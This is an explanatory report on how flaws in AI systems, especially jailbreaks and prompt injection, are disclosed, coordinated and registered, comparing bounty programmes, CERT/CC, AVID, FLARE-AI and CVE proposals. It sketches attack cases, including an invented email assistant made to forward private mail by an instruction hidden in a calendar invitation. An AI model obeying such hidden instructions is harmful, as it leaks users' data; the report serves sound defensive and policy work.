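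Detecting whether an update reduces successful attacks would take a lot of data. Suppose one session in 100,000 ends in a successful injection and the update halves that rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 4.7 million sessions in each group. It would expect about 47 successful attacks in the group without the update and 24 in the group with it. A popular browser might have enough sessions within the week, but a small company with an email assistant would have to pool its results with others.

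Withholding a security fix from half the users is hard to justify if the danger is serious, though companies often release updates in stages. A week is also too short for attackers to adapt, so the developer would have to keep counting attacks for months. By then everyone would have the update, and the developer could only compare its product with other products. Several companies would have to count attacks in the same way to make that comparison, and their counts would also show whether attackers had moved from one product to another.

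This kind of study isn't possible for weapons, because the events are too rare to count and a single one could be catastrophic. Developers will have to judge those safeguards by how long skilled people take to break them and how useful the resulting answers are.

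## Where flaws in AI systems are reported and recorded today

Suppose an independent researcher finds a jailbreak that works on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and wants all three companies to fix it before anyone misuses it. One report to Meta was enough for the React flaw, but this researcher has to work out whom to tell, what she may tell them and whether anybody will reply. Even if all three companies respond, their customers will probably have no reference number to look up for the jailbreak.

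### One jailbreak, three companies

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the options open to someone in her position. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. They are not neutral, but they quote the companies' published terms.

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement before they can report through either programme. OpenAI's agreement covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's forbids researchers to disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave,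 it is unclear whether a researcher could still tell a second developer that its models are vulnerable too. A researcher who joins OpenAI's programme first may have to keep quiet while the same jailbreak still works on Claude and Gemini.

The rules are looser if her jailbreak unlocks help with hacking. Anthropic has a separate programme for hacking jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its hacking abilities within days of its launch. Anthropic may also think that a leaked weapons jailbreak would do more damage than a leaked hacking jailbreak. The same technique could therefore fall under very different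 rules depending on which forbidden questions she tried.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme, saying that fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and points people to the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found that a user can give a reply a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or report it as unlawful. Neither option has a place to describe the method used to get the reply, and neither comes with a commitment that anyone will act on the report.

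Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks from their programmes, though SpaceXAI gives an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Somebody may have read the message and fixed the problem without telling him, but he has no way to know.

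Gleave's organisation has personal contacts at several developers who listen to its findings, but they dispute how severe the findings are and decide for themselves when to fix them. Most companies grade jailbreaks by criteria they don't publish, so developers may differ widely on how serious the same finding is. Anthropic recently published a scale for grading jailbreaks that enable hacking, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

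Some jailbreakers give up on these reporting channels and post their findings on X instead. A post reaches all three companies at once, but it also reaches people who want to use the jailbreak.

The companies might also pass her report to one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. How much they share through it is not public. In *FLARE-AI*, a study of reporting systems for AI flaws, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both. A confidential exchange could leave little evidence, but the researcher can't count on her report being shared, and a small company that has built a product on one of the models can't consult the reports that members exchange.

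### Registers that cover more than one company

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University is the best place to report a flaw that affects several companies. Since 1988 it has taken reports about any vendor's software, coordinated repairs among the affected vendors and published advisories afterwards. It now accepts reports about AI systems too. However, Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, and that even fewer knew about coordinators like CERT/CC.

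CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has a form for organisations, particularly those in government and critical infrastructure, to report security incidents. The researcher's jailbreak has not caused an incident, as far as she knows, so this form is the wrong place to report it.

MITRE, a nonprofit that helps run the CVE programme, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. In October 2024 it added a scheme for businesses to share AI incidents confidentially. MITRE's Christina Liaghati told IT Brew (2024) that defenders needed more data on how AI systems are "attacked in the wild". A security team can learn from ATLAS that a class of attack exists and how it tends to unfold, but not which versions of which models are vulnerable today. ATLAS is therefore closer to the CWE list of weakness types than to CVE.

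The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open-source project run by the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, looks most like a CVE register for AI. It gives each vulnerability its own identifier and short description. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, counted 40 vulnerabilities on its public website, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. The CVE programme's total for 2026, by comparison, averages more than 250 records a day. The researchers also found ten reports of concrete cases, five from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025. AVID may have received material that its website doesn't display, but on this count the public list has no vulnerability entry from the period when developers released the models they now sell.

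One of the 2025 reports concerns a small model that rates text as positive or negative. Its rating of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" changes with the country. Someone pointed out this flaw on Twitter in March 2022, about three years before it was added to the register. CVE was never meant to cover this kind of flaw, since it occurs without anyone attacking the model.

The AI Incident Database is much larger. In March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports, according to a tracker at MIT that Krawczyk and colleagues cite. The incidents include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a wrongful arrest after a mistake by facial-recognition software. The database relies mainly on news coverage, and its editors merge articles about the same event into a single entry. One of the editors, Daniel Atherton, told TIME that journalists cover only some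 incidents and that people submit only some of that coverage. A rise in the count can therefore reflect more press interest as well as more harm. Most entries lack the optional labels for the cause of the failure, so a developer can't simply filter for every incident that began with a prompt injection. Independent researchers run the AIAAIC Repository, which collects similar incidents and controversies.

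The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries, has a monitor that tracks AI incidents and hazards (conditions that could lead to an incident). It has also designed a common format for reporting incidents. The public can't yet submit reports in that format, but some governments, including the Dutch, use it to share information internally.

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, runs a bounty programme for AI flaws called 0DIN, which pays researchers for new attacks on any company's models and coordinates with the developers. It has turned some of this material into a free scanner. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announces 179 openly available tests in 35 families of vulnerability, plus six drawn from the bounty programme. Nearly 500 more tests, for attacks that 0DIN has not yet disclosed, come only with the managed edition for businesses.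 The free scanner is probably the most practical thing on this list for the small company with the email assistant, because the company can test its own product without waiting for someone to report a flaw. However, the free scanner lacks tests for most of the newest attacks.

Suppose that company hears a rumour about the researcher's jailbreak and wants to know whether the model its assistant runs on is vulnerable, and whether the developer has fixed it. For React, it could find both answers on one page. For the jailbreak, it would need a public record that identifies the flaw, lists the affected models from every developer and gives the status of each repair. None of these places routinely keeps such a record. CERT/CC could publish an advisory with much of this information for a particular flaw, but developers don't regularly report jailbreaks to it and aren't required to.

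### Twelve forms, compared

Longpre and colleagues presented their study at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026. They compared 12 reporting systems and, between June and August 2025, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The experts included 14 academics, nine people from AI developers, four from coordination bodies and three from bug bounty platforms.

| System | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
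|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, content form | Safety incidents in its own systems | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| OpenAI, security form | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, security form | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google, AI security form | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
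| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| Mozilla 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents already reported elsewhere | 9 | 10 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| AIAAIC | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 9 | 10 | No |
| OECD format | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 7 | 29 | No |

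Longpre and colleagues group their findings into five problems. The first is that people can't find the right channel or tell what will happen to their report. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Nine have some route to public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations.

The second problem is that reporting systems differ in scope. Some accept only vulnerabilities and others only incidents, and a reporter may have to read a lot of documentation to find out which. Google, for example, distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bounty programme. The systems also classify harms differently, which makes their records hard to combine.

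Third, the forms collect different amounts of information, from 7 fields in OpenAI's security form to 53 in MITRE's. A long form discourages people from reporting, but a short one may leave out what the recipient needs. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the exact model and version, how the reporter accessed it and where the reporter was. The fix may differ depending on whether someone used Claude on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface or inside another company's product. Of these details, most forms have a field only for the model's name. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms cover whether the flaw is already public, which recipients said was critical for deciding what to handle first.

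The fourth problem, which the researcher ran into, is that the recipient of a report seldom passes it on, so she has to tell every affected company herself. Even a conscientious person might not do this more than once, because filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

The fifth concerns reports that could get the reporter arrested. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, even keeping the evidence may be a crime. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this in its form.

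Longpre and colleagues looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic opened its programme for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5. The Anthropic form in their table is for ordinary security reports, so its permissive entries on anonymity and publication don't apply to the weapons bounty, which has a non-disclosure agreement. The comparison also covers only the fields on each form, not what happens after someone submits it. Barton-Cooper's message to SpaceXAI, for example, would have failed even if he had sent it through an excellent form.

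### One form, many recipients

Longpre and colleagues also built FLARE-AI (short for "flaw reporting for AI"), an open-source website where a person can write one report about a flaw in any AI system and send it to several organisations.

The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the first two answers sort the report into one of four types. The researcher's jailbreak has caused no known harm but could help an attacker, so it counts as a vulnerability. The email assistant's mix-up between the two Annas would count as a hazard until a message went to the wrong person, and as an incident after that.

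These answers determine which later questions appear. The researcher must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. She selects the affected products, and the site displays the policies that the flaw might violate. She can also add figures on how often the jailbreak works. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), an earlier proposal that overlaps with this one, recommended such figures for flaws in a model's outputs.

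At the end, the site produces a structured file that other software can read, and suggests recipients based on what she entered. If she listed all three companies' models, it suggests all three companies and suitable coordinators and databases. She decides who gets the file. She can also download it and send it herself, in which case the site keeps no copy.

Much of the design is a compromise between the people who send reports and the people who receive them. Security researchers warned that too many required fields would put them off, while developers wanted more detail. Some questions were also ambiguous. Academics couldn't tell whether "autonomy", one of the categories of harm, meant a person's loss of independence or a model's ability to copy itself.

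Two people who report the same flaw may well still answer the sorting questions differently. Even the paper's own sample report is debatable. It describes a researcher who extracted part of OpenAI's models through their public interface, and it classifies this as a real-world incident that has already caused harm, although the researcher discovered it by testing. Many security people would call it a vulnerability.

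FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally by default. This leaves the reporter in control and avoids creating a collection of unfixed flaws that someone could steal, but it also means that FLARE-AI is not a register. Each report gets its own identifier, so two researchers who independently report the same jailbreak get different ones, whereas a CVE number identifies the flaw itself. Someone downstream, such as AVID or CERT/CC, would have to notice that the two reports match. The email company also can't search FLARE-AI for flaws in its model.

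There is little evidence so far that FLARE-AI works. Security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to changes in the form. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports, gets them handled faster or improves coordination. A natural first test would be to give people known flaws that affect several developers, have half the people report them through FLARE-AI and half through the existing forms, and count how many of the affected developers in each case received a usable report within a week.

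When the FLARE-AI site launched on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues called it a demo that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. Its most important connection is to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI can send a report into VINCE, the platform on which CERT/CC coordinates software vulnerabilities. Staff at CERT/CC and on the university's AI security response team review the report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the response team and co-wrote the FLARE-AI paper, says they can also issue CVE numbers and public notes. That would give the researcher most of what she wants if her jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under CVE's rules, which is disputed.

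Neither announcement gives the number of reports received or flaws fixed. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave called FLARE-AI a concrete first step but noted that it depends on the developers choosing to engage. The Argentine news site El Destape, in *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas*, reports that specialists expect it will also be hard to filter out irrelevant reports and to win the support of bodies with enough authority to validate the rest.

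### Flaws in AI and flaws found by AI

AI models have become very good at finding flaws in ordinary software, and several 2026 announcements about this sounded as if someone had already built a shared register for AI. Headlines about "AI vulnerabilities" can refer to flaws that AI finds or to flaws in AI itself. If Claude finds a memory error in curl, the flaw is in curl and gets a CVE number in the usual way. A jailbreak of Claude exploits a flaw in Claude or its safeguards.

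The CVE programme's online forum on 30 July 2026, "AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery", was about flaws that AI finds. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered. The organisers wanted to hear how AI was changing the work of people who find, number and repair software flaws (CVE Program, 2026). A few participants raised risks that come from using AI, such as prompt attacks and data leaks, but these were a side topic.

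The programme has also designed a six-month pilot in which leading AI companies could become CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) for flaws they find in other people's software. CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires reproducible evidence and a check by a human. The AI company can't number a flaw in a product whose maker is a CNA. If the maker isn't one, the AI company must contact the maker and offer it the choice of another CNA, and can assign the number itself after 72 hours if nobody else has. The rules as a whole only make sense for software, since each record must point to a repository or a download and should give the range of released versions affected. However, one sentence in the document mentions "frontier labs' products and applications", which may add to the confusion.

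Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the US government announced in July 2026, has the same focus. TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan* describes it as a response to the number of software flaws that advanced models are exposing. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much but that the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports on OpenAI's plan of October 2026, which sets out five stages for handling flaws that AI finds and lets a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. None of these schemes would give the researcher with the jailbreak a place to report it.

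### What the flood means for CVE

These schemes still matter to anyone who wants CVE to take on flaws in AI models, because they show how busy the programme already is. TechTarget reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found 10,000 significant vulnerabilities in one month of screening by a coalition of companies. Some people at the forum said incoming reports had risen tenfold or more. Many of the reports were duplicates or wrong. Early AI-written reports were often obvious rubbish, but the newer ones are harder to dismiss at a glance because they look professional even when the vulnerability doesn't exist.

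Participants said that the main bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking them. They described backlogs in publishing CVE records, delays in issuing numbers, and exhausted staff. Daniel Larson of CISA described the CNAs of last resort, which handle flaws outside every other CNA's scope. These CNAs may have to decide on incomplete information, and they depend on software makers who are too overloaded to confirm a finding in time. AI tools also find flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign the number.

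Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued against alarm in a forum talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled". He said that CVE is a naming system, so a longer list mostly means that people are getting better at finding and documenting flaws, and only a small share of them need urgent action. AI also saves time in drafting records and reproducing problems, and one panel heard that about 80% of a set of AI-written fixes needed no changes from a human. The facilitators treated the poll of participants as a trial run for a broader survey, and it may overrepresent people with a backlog, who had more reason than others to attend a four-hour discussion of the problem. But even if a longer list doesn't make the world more dangerous, people still have to process it.

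When companies limit submissions to cope with a growing number of reports, they can also keep out the most important ones. Apple received a flood of poor AI-written bug reports and limited how many each researcher could submit, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. An Italian start-up then used ChatGPT to find a serious flaw in macOS but couldn't report it, because Apple had blocked the start-up from submitting more reports. Apple has since contacted the start-up.

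A register for AI flaws would probably attract the same kind of flood, especially if it made reporting as easy as FLARE-AI tries to. Security researchers warned the FLARE-AI team that near-identical reports, with small changes to the prompt, could overwhelm the system, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning. Checking the remaining reports would take longer than checking reports about ordinary software, because a jailbreak that succeeds once in 50 attempts will usually fail every time for someone who tries it ten times, which makes the report look false.

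## The case for a shared register of AI flaws

Supporters of a shared register acknowledge that it would attract bad reports, but they think not having one does more harm. Developers find and repair the same flaw separately. A company that buys a model can't look up its known weaknesses, nobody can count flaws or measure how long repairs take, and a red team's findings stay with whoever paid for the test. The case rests partly on evidence about AI and partly on the assumption that what worked for software would also work for AI.

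In *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*, an organiser of the first two Generative Red Teams at DEF CON argues that the effective way for a software company to prove its security is to do its best before release and then respond well to its mistakes. Hiring a firm to attack the product before release counts for little if someone finds a major vulnerability afterwards. Outsiders can judge how well the company responds only if they can see a record of its mistakes.

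### Finding the same flaw again

There is good evidence that the same flaws affect models from different companies. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls flaws "transferable" when they affect systems from more than one developer, and cites the prevalence of transferable jailbreaks as a reason for urgency. Attacks collected in Gray Swan's 2025 competition also worked on models that were not part of it. A flaw that one developer repairs may therefore remain in a rival's model until someone finds it again.

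Nobody seems to have measured how much work this wastes. Red-teamers took 33 hours on average to find a serious vulnerability in one version of Anthropic's classifiers. If five developers each spent that long finding the same flaw, they would spend 165 hours in total. If one developer found it and shared it, and the other four each needed four hours to check their own models, the total would be 49 hours. This would save time on finding the flaw, but each developer would still have to repair its own model.

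Experience with software suggests a smaller saving. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, a panellist from Broadcom described organisations that find a vulnerability and then receive the same finding from outsiders months later, even though software flaws have had shared CVE numbers for more than 25 years. A register can't stop two teams from finding the same flaw in the same month, and it can't list a flaw that a team hasn't yet disclosed.

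### Checking a model before buying it

This complaint is true, as the small company with the email assistant would find. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, says that too many organisations adopting AI are "oblivious" to its vulnerabilities. Developers can't easily warn everyone, either. Companies often build general-purpose models into products without telling the public, as Longpre and Appel point out in their summary for Stanford CRFM, so nobody has a full list of the people who need to know. With a public register, those people could look up the flaws themselves.

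It is less certain that the look-up would work. Speakers at the CVE forum said that even for ordinary software, inconsistent product names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to link a flaw in a component to the products that contain it. Customers then get false alarms that someone has to sort out by hand.

Models would probably be harder to look up. Most run as online services whose users can't see the version, and once the developer has fixed a problem, nobody outside can reproduce it, as Cattell and Ghosh note. For a look-up to work, developers would have to publish stable version names, and product makers would have to reveal which version they use. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes an "AI bill of materials" for this, listing a system's base model, data sources and software. Cattell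 and Ghosh warn that good tools exist for tracing software components but not datasets that change over time.

### Counting flaws and timing repairs

Solid evidence supports the complaint about counting. A revised version of *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine collections of AI incidents and flaws, using figures from June 2025. The smallest had 31 entries and the largest more than 4,500. Adding up the entries would be meaningless, because some collections contain news stories about harm and others contain bugs that researchers submitted. Five of the nine relied on public material such as press reports and research papers.

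A register could show repair times only if it recorded when each flaw was reported and when it was repaired. Fazelnia and colleagues propose a record with 15 fields, including one for the report date and one for whether the flaw is "unresolved" or "patched", but none for the date of the patch.

Common identifiers would also make it possible to estimate how many flaws nobody has found, which matters a great deal to the dispute over repeated testing. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and seeing how many animals turn up in both. If one red team finds *n*₁ flaws in a model, another finds *n*₂, and *m* are the same, the total is roughly

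*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

Suppose the two teams find 40 and 30 flaws, with 12 in common. The estimated total is 100, of which they have found 58, so another few rounds of testing might find most of the rest. If they have only one flaw in common, the estimate is 1,200, and fixing flaws one at a time looks hopeless. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice both teams will find the easy ones, which makes the estimate too low. At present outsiders can't make this estimate, because each team describes its findings in its own way and few of the lists are public.

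### What stays with the client

Red teams' findings mostly stay with the company that ordered the test, as with OpenAI's internal report on Astra. The non-disclosure agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe bind outside researchers too. Some knowledge still spreads, because contractors work for several developers and Gray Swan reuses attacks from its competitions, but this mainly helps companies that can pay for the testing.

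A register can't include findings that a contract keeps secret. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues therefore propose combining their register with disclosure programmes that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and with a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Many companies' terms of service forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which could describe a lot of honest testing. The safe harbour would help independent researchers, but a contracted red team would still need its client's permission to share its findings, so developers would have to agree to submit those findings themselves.

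### Four designs

The main proposals differ in what they count as a flaw as well as in who would be in charge.

| Proposal | What it would record | Who would run it | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattell and Ghosh | Breaches of what a developer says its system does | The developer, with an independent panel for appeals | The public, except for confidential evidence shown to the panel |
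| Longpre, Klyman and colleagues | Flaws of any kind in general-purpose AI | A new coordination centre | Affected companies and agencies, then the public after a delay |
| Fazelnia and colleagues | AI vulnerabilities, in 15 standard fields | Numbering authorities that feed a global database | Developers, security staff and regulators |
| Bieringer and colleagues | Attacks that succeeded, and the weaknesses they used | An independent body with regular audits | The public in part, and researchers with controlled access |

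Cattell and Ghosh note that everyone expects a model to make mistakes. One spam message in the inbox is not worth reporting, but a reliable way of getting any spam past the filter is. They want each developer to publish the system's "intent" (what it should do, with figures where possible) and its "scope" (known problems that people needn't report), so that others can test the system against what was promised. For example, a maker of malware detectors might promise to flag no more than one in 1,000 harmless files. A customer who finds that the detector flags five in 1,000 could then submit those files as evidence.

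The developer could reject the report because the files don't show what the customer claims, the problem is out of scope, or the sample is biased. The customer could appeal to the panel, which could look at the developer's confidential data without publishing it. The system would also keep the files, rerun them from time to time, and reopen the case if a later model failed again. In the published version, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee again argue that machine learning needs its own disclosure process.

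The panel is the best part of this plan, since a developer is often the only party that can check a report about its own model. The weakness is that the developer also writes the promise, and can exclude from its scope anything it doesn't intend to fix, or can't fix, within a year. One of the sample statements excludes prompt injection, so the email company could find nothing in the register about the flaw that worries it most.

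Longpre, Klyman and colleagues care more about getting each report to everyone who can act on it. They propose a centre that would send reports to model developers, data providers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the delay before publication and handle requests for more time. The researcher with the three-company jailbreak now has to do this work herself, and the centre would do it for her. FLARE-AI is a first attempt at part of this work.

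**A database modelled on CVE.** Fazelnia and colleagues propose the system closest to the one used for software, with AI-CVE numbers, a list of AI weakness types and numbering authorities that could include vendors, researchers and bug bounty firms. Their sample record, for membership inference (an attack that works out whether a particular person's data was in a model's training set), shows how hard such records are to fill in. The record lists Facebook as the creator of a model it identifies as a Google and Amazon service. It also gives a severity score of 9.0 out of 10, although they say in the same paper that finding a reliable way to score AI flaws needs more research.

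**A record of attacks that worked.** Bieringer and colleagues would record which weaknesses attackers exploit in practice, so that developers know what to test first. They think a list of vulnerabilities would tell people little, because virtually every model has the well-known ones. Companies could share harmful inputs in batches, which would give developers time to prepare and spread the cost. If a company can't reveal its model, it could show the same root cause on a public one. For example, someone who found that a certain string made a private model repeat sensitive training data could demonstrate this on an open model, and other developers could then check theirs. Bieringer and colleagues admit that finding the root cause may be "hard to impossible".

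A register that lists attacks only after they have succeeded would help developers choose tests. But a buyer also wants to know whether a particular product is still vulnerable, even if no criminal has noticed the flaw yet.

### What CERT/CC has learned

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has handled reports about machine learning for years, with uneven results in two early cases. Proofpoint's email security system returned its model's exact output, which let attackers copy the model with relatively few queries. That flaw got a CVE number, the first for a problem caused by a machine-learning model, according to Cattell and Ghosh. Researchers at Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's malware detector. CERT/CC published a note about the Cylance flaw, but the flaw got no CVE number, so anyone who relied on CVE records would have missed it.

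Staff at CERT/CC had considered numbering such flaws more systematically. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) ran a thought experiment about what would happen to vulnerability management if machine learning flaws received CVE numbers. In August 2024, Allen Householder, who had worked on that paper, and colleagues described what CERT/CC had learned from coordinating disclosure for AI systems. Bieringer and colleagues cite these lessons to support their view that AI vulnerabilities differ fundamentally from others. They also think it is unclear whether gradual changes to the ordinary process will be enough.

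CERT/CC's parent institute set up a response team for AI security in 2023, before those lessons appeared. The institute's director, Paul Nielsen, said its research "reinforces the need for a coordination center in the AI ecosystem", according to Carnegie Mellon University. The institute is not neutral, because it would be an obvious host for such a centre, but few others have handled as many real cases.

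### An entry for the email assistant

The invented email assistant shows what a useful entry might contain. A tester made it forward an old invoice by hiding an instruction in a calendar invitation. The details below are also made up.

| Field | Entry | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | AIF-2026-0417 | Everyone, to be sure they mean the same flaw |
| Product | Email assistant, releases 2.0 to 2.3 | Customers checking their own release |
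| Underlying model | Name, exact version and how the product connects to it | The model's developer and makers of other products that use it |
| Type of flaw | Indirect prompt injection; invitations reach the model without an "untrusted" label | Testers looking for the same mistake elsewhere |
| What the attacker needs | The victim's email address; no click by the victim | Security staff working out who is exposed |
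| Conditions | The assistant can read mail and send it without approval | Customers who could switch off sending |
| Consequence | Private mail reaches a stranger, against the company's policy | Customers' privacy and legal staff |
| Severity | High if the assistant sends mail unattended, low if it only writes drafts | Administrators deciding what to repair first |
| Success rate | 48 of 400 attempts; at least one success in 17 of 100 scenarios, with four attempts at each | Buyers and researchers |
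| Real attacks | None found in 90 days of outgoing mail | Incident investigators |
| Other products tested | Two, of which one was vulnerable | Coordinators such as CERT/CC |
| Repair | Release 2.4 labels invitations and asks before writing to a new address | Customers, and makers of similar products |
| Retest | No successes in 300 attempts on release 2.4; repeat whenever the model changes | Buyers, and the company's own testers |
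| Dates | Found 2 March, repaired 16 March, published 30 March | Anyone measuring repair times |
| Finder and contact | The tester's name and the company's security address | People with questions, and the tester's next employer |
| Working attack | Withheld from the public; approved testers can ask for it | Developers checking their own systems |

Most of these fields correspond to items in the list from Fazelnia and colleagues. The success rate and the policy come from the standard report that Stanford CRFM describes. The line on real attacks follows Bieringer and colleagues, and the retest follows Cattell and Ghosh. The last row is a compromise, because a published attack might help criminals more than customers.

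Each flaw needs two severity scores because the harm it causes depends on where the system is used, as Microsoft's red team also stressed, and a single score would mislead some customers.

Release 2.4 of the assistant blocks attacks through invitations, but the model may still obey an instruction in an attached file. Because that tendency could affect every product built on the model, the model's developer might need a separate entry, linked to the assistant's entry. The assistant's entry is easy to justify because it names the release that contains the mistake and the release that fixes it. An entry for the model would be more controversial, and NVIDIA objects to giving models CVE numbers at all.

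### Extend CVE, start again or connect what exists

People who want to extend CVE can point out that security teams already use it. Chris Gibson, who heads FIRST, a global alliance of incident response teams, wants one federated database instead of separate regional ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST CEO Calls for Global CVE Collaboration amid AI Vulnerability Tsunami*. He was talking about the many vulnerabilities that AI tools find, so his argument applies to flaws in models only by analogy. But it fits the email assistant well, because that flaw was partly a missing label in ordinary code and partly a weakness in the model. If there were two separate registers, it might not be recorded in either.

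Bieringer and colleagues say that adapting existing methods is "doomed to fail". CVE covers harm to a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, which leaves out a chatbot that gives bad mental-health advice, and its staff already have more reports than they can handle. Bieringer and colleagues also cite CVE's funding scare in 2025 as a reason not to depend on one government. A new body would need money too, and people to send it reports. The AI Vulnerability Database already exists, but its public list of vulnerabilities stops in 2023.

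Longpre, Klyman and colleagues propose adding a centre between the existing organisations, and the link from FLARE-AI to CERT/CC's platform is a small version of this. This approach is probably the cheapest option and the easiest to abandon if it fails. But links don't create records, and the AI Vulnerability Database had 53 entries when Bieringer and colleagues counted, although they list it as already connected to the US National Vulnerability Database, MITRE and the AI Incident Database.

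These options overlap more than the argument suggests. A coordination centre could request a CVE number when a flaw qualifies and issue its own when it doesn't, as long as each record pointed to the other. This work could also start before the severity scores and weakness types are finished. Cattell and Ghosh recall that the standard lists of products and weaknesses and the severity scale arrived only in the mid-2000s, years after the first CVE numbers. CVE could start with little more than names because people could usually agree on whether two reports described the same bug, but they may not agree on whether two differently worded jailbreaks that get the same forbidden answer are the same flaw.

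## Can a model's behaviour be registered as a vulnerability?

A jailbreak can get a CVE number only if it counts as a vulnerability. The chip-maker NVIDIA, which has its own AI red team, thinks that a model's behaviour almost never should. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* describes a model as a file of numbers, its "weights", that does nothing until other software loads it. NVIDIA wants CVE numbers to go to that software, because that is where people can exploit and repair weaknesses.

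NVIDIA sorts the CVEs proposed for models into three categories. Some are for ordinary bugs in the software around a model, such as careless handling of user sessions. Others are for tampering with the weights or the training data, which NVIDIA would leave to supply-chain security, meaning checks on where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it. The rest are for statistical behaviour, such as memorisation of training data or susceptibility to adversarial prompts, and most of the dispute is about these.

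NVIDIA compares jailbreaks and similar attacks to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker sends a database many queries and recovers a secret one bit at a time. The database answers every query correctly, and the fault lies with the website that let a stranger query it. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model is likewise computing its output as designed, and that the application around it has failed to control access or catch the malicious prompt. It makes the same argument about attackers who copy a model by querying it or who work out what was in its training data. If a model file runs malicious code as it loads, NVIDIA blames the file format or the loading software, since switching to a safer format removes the danger.

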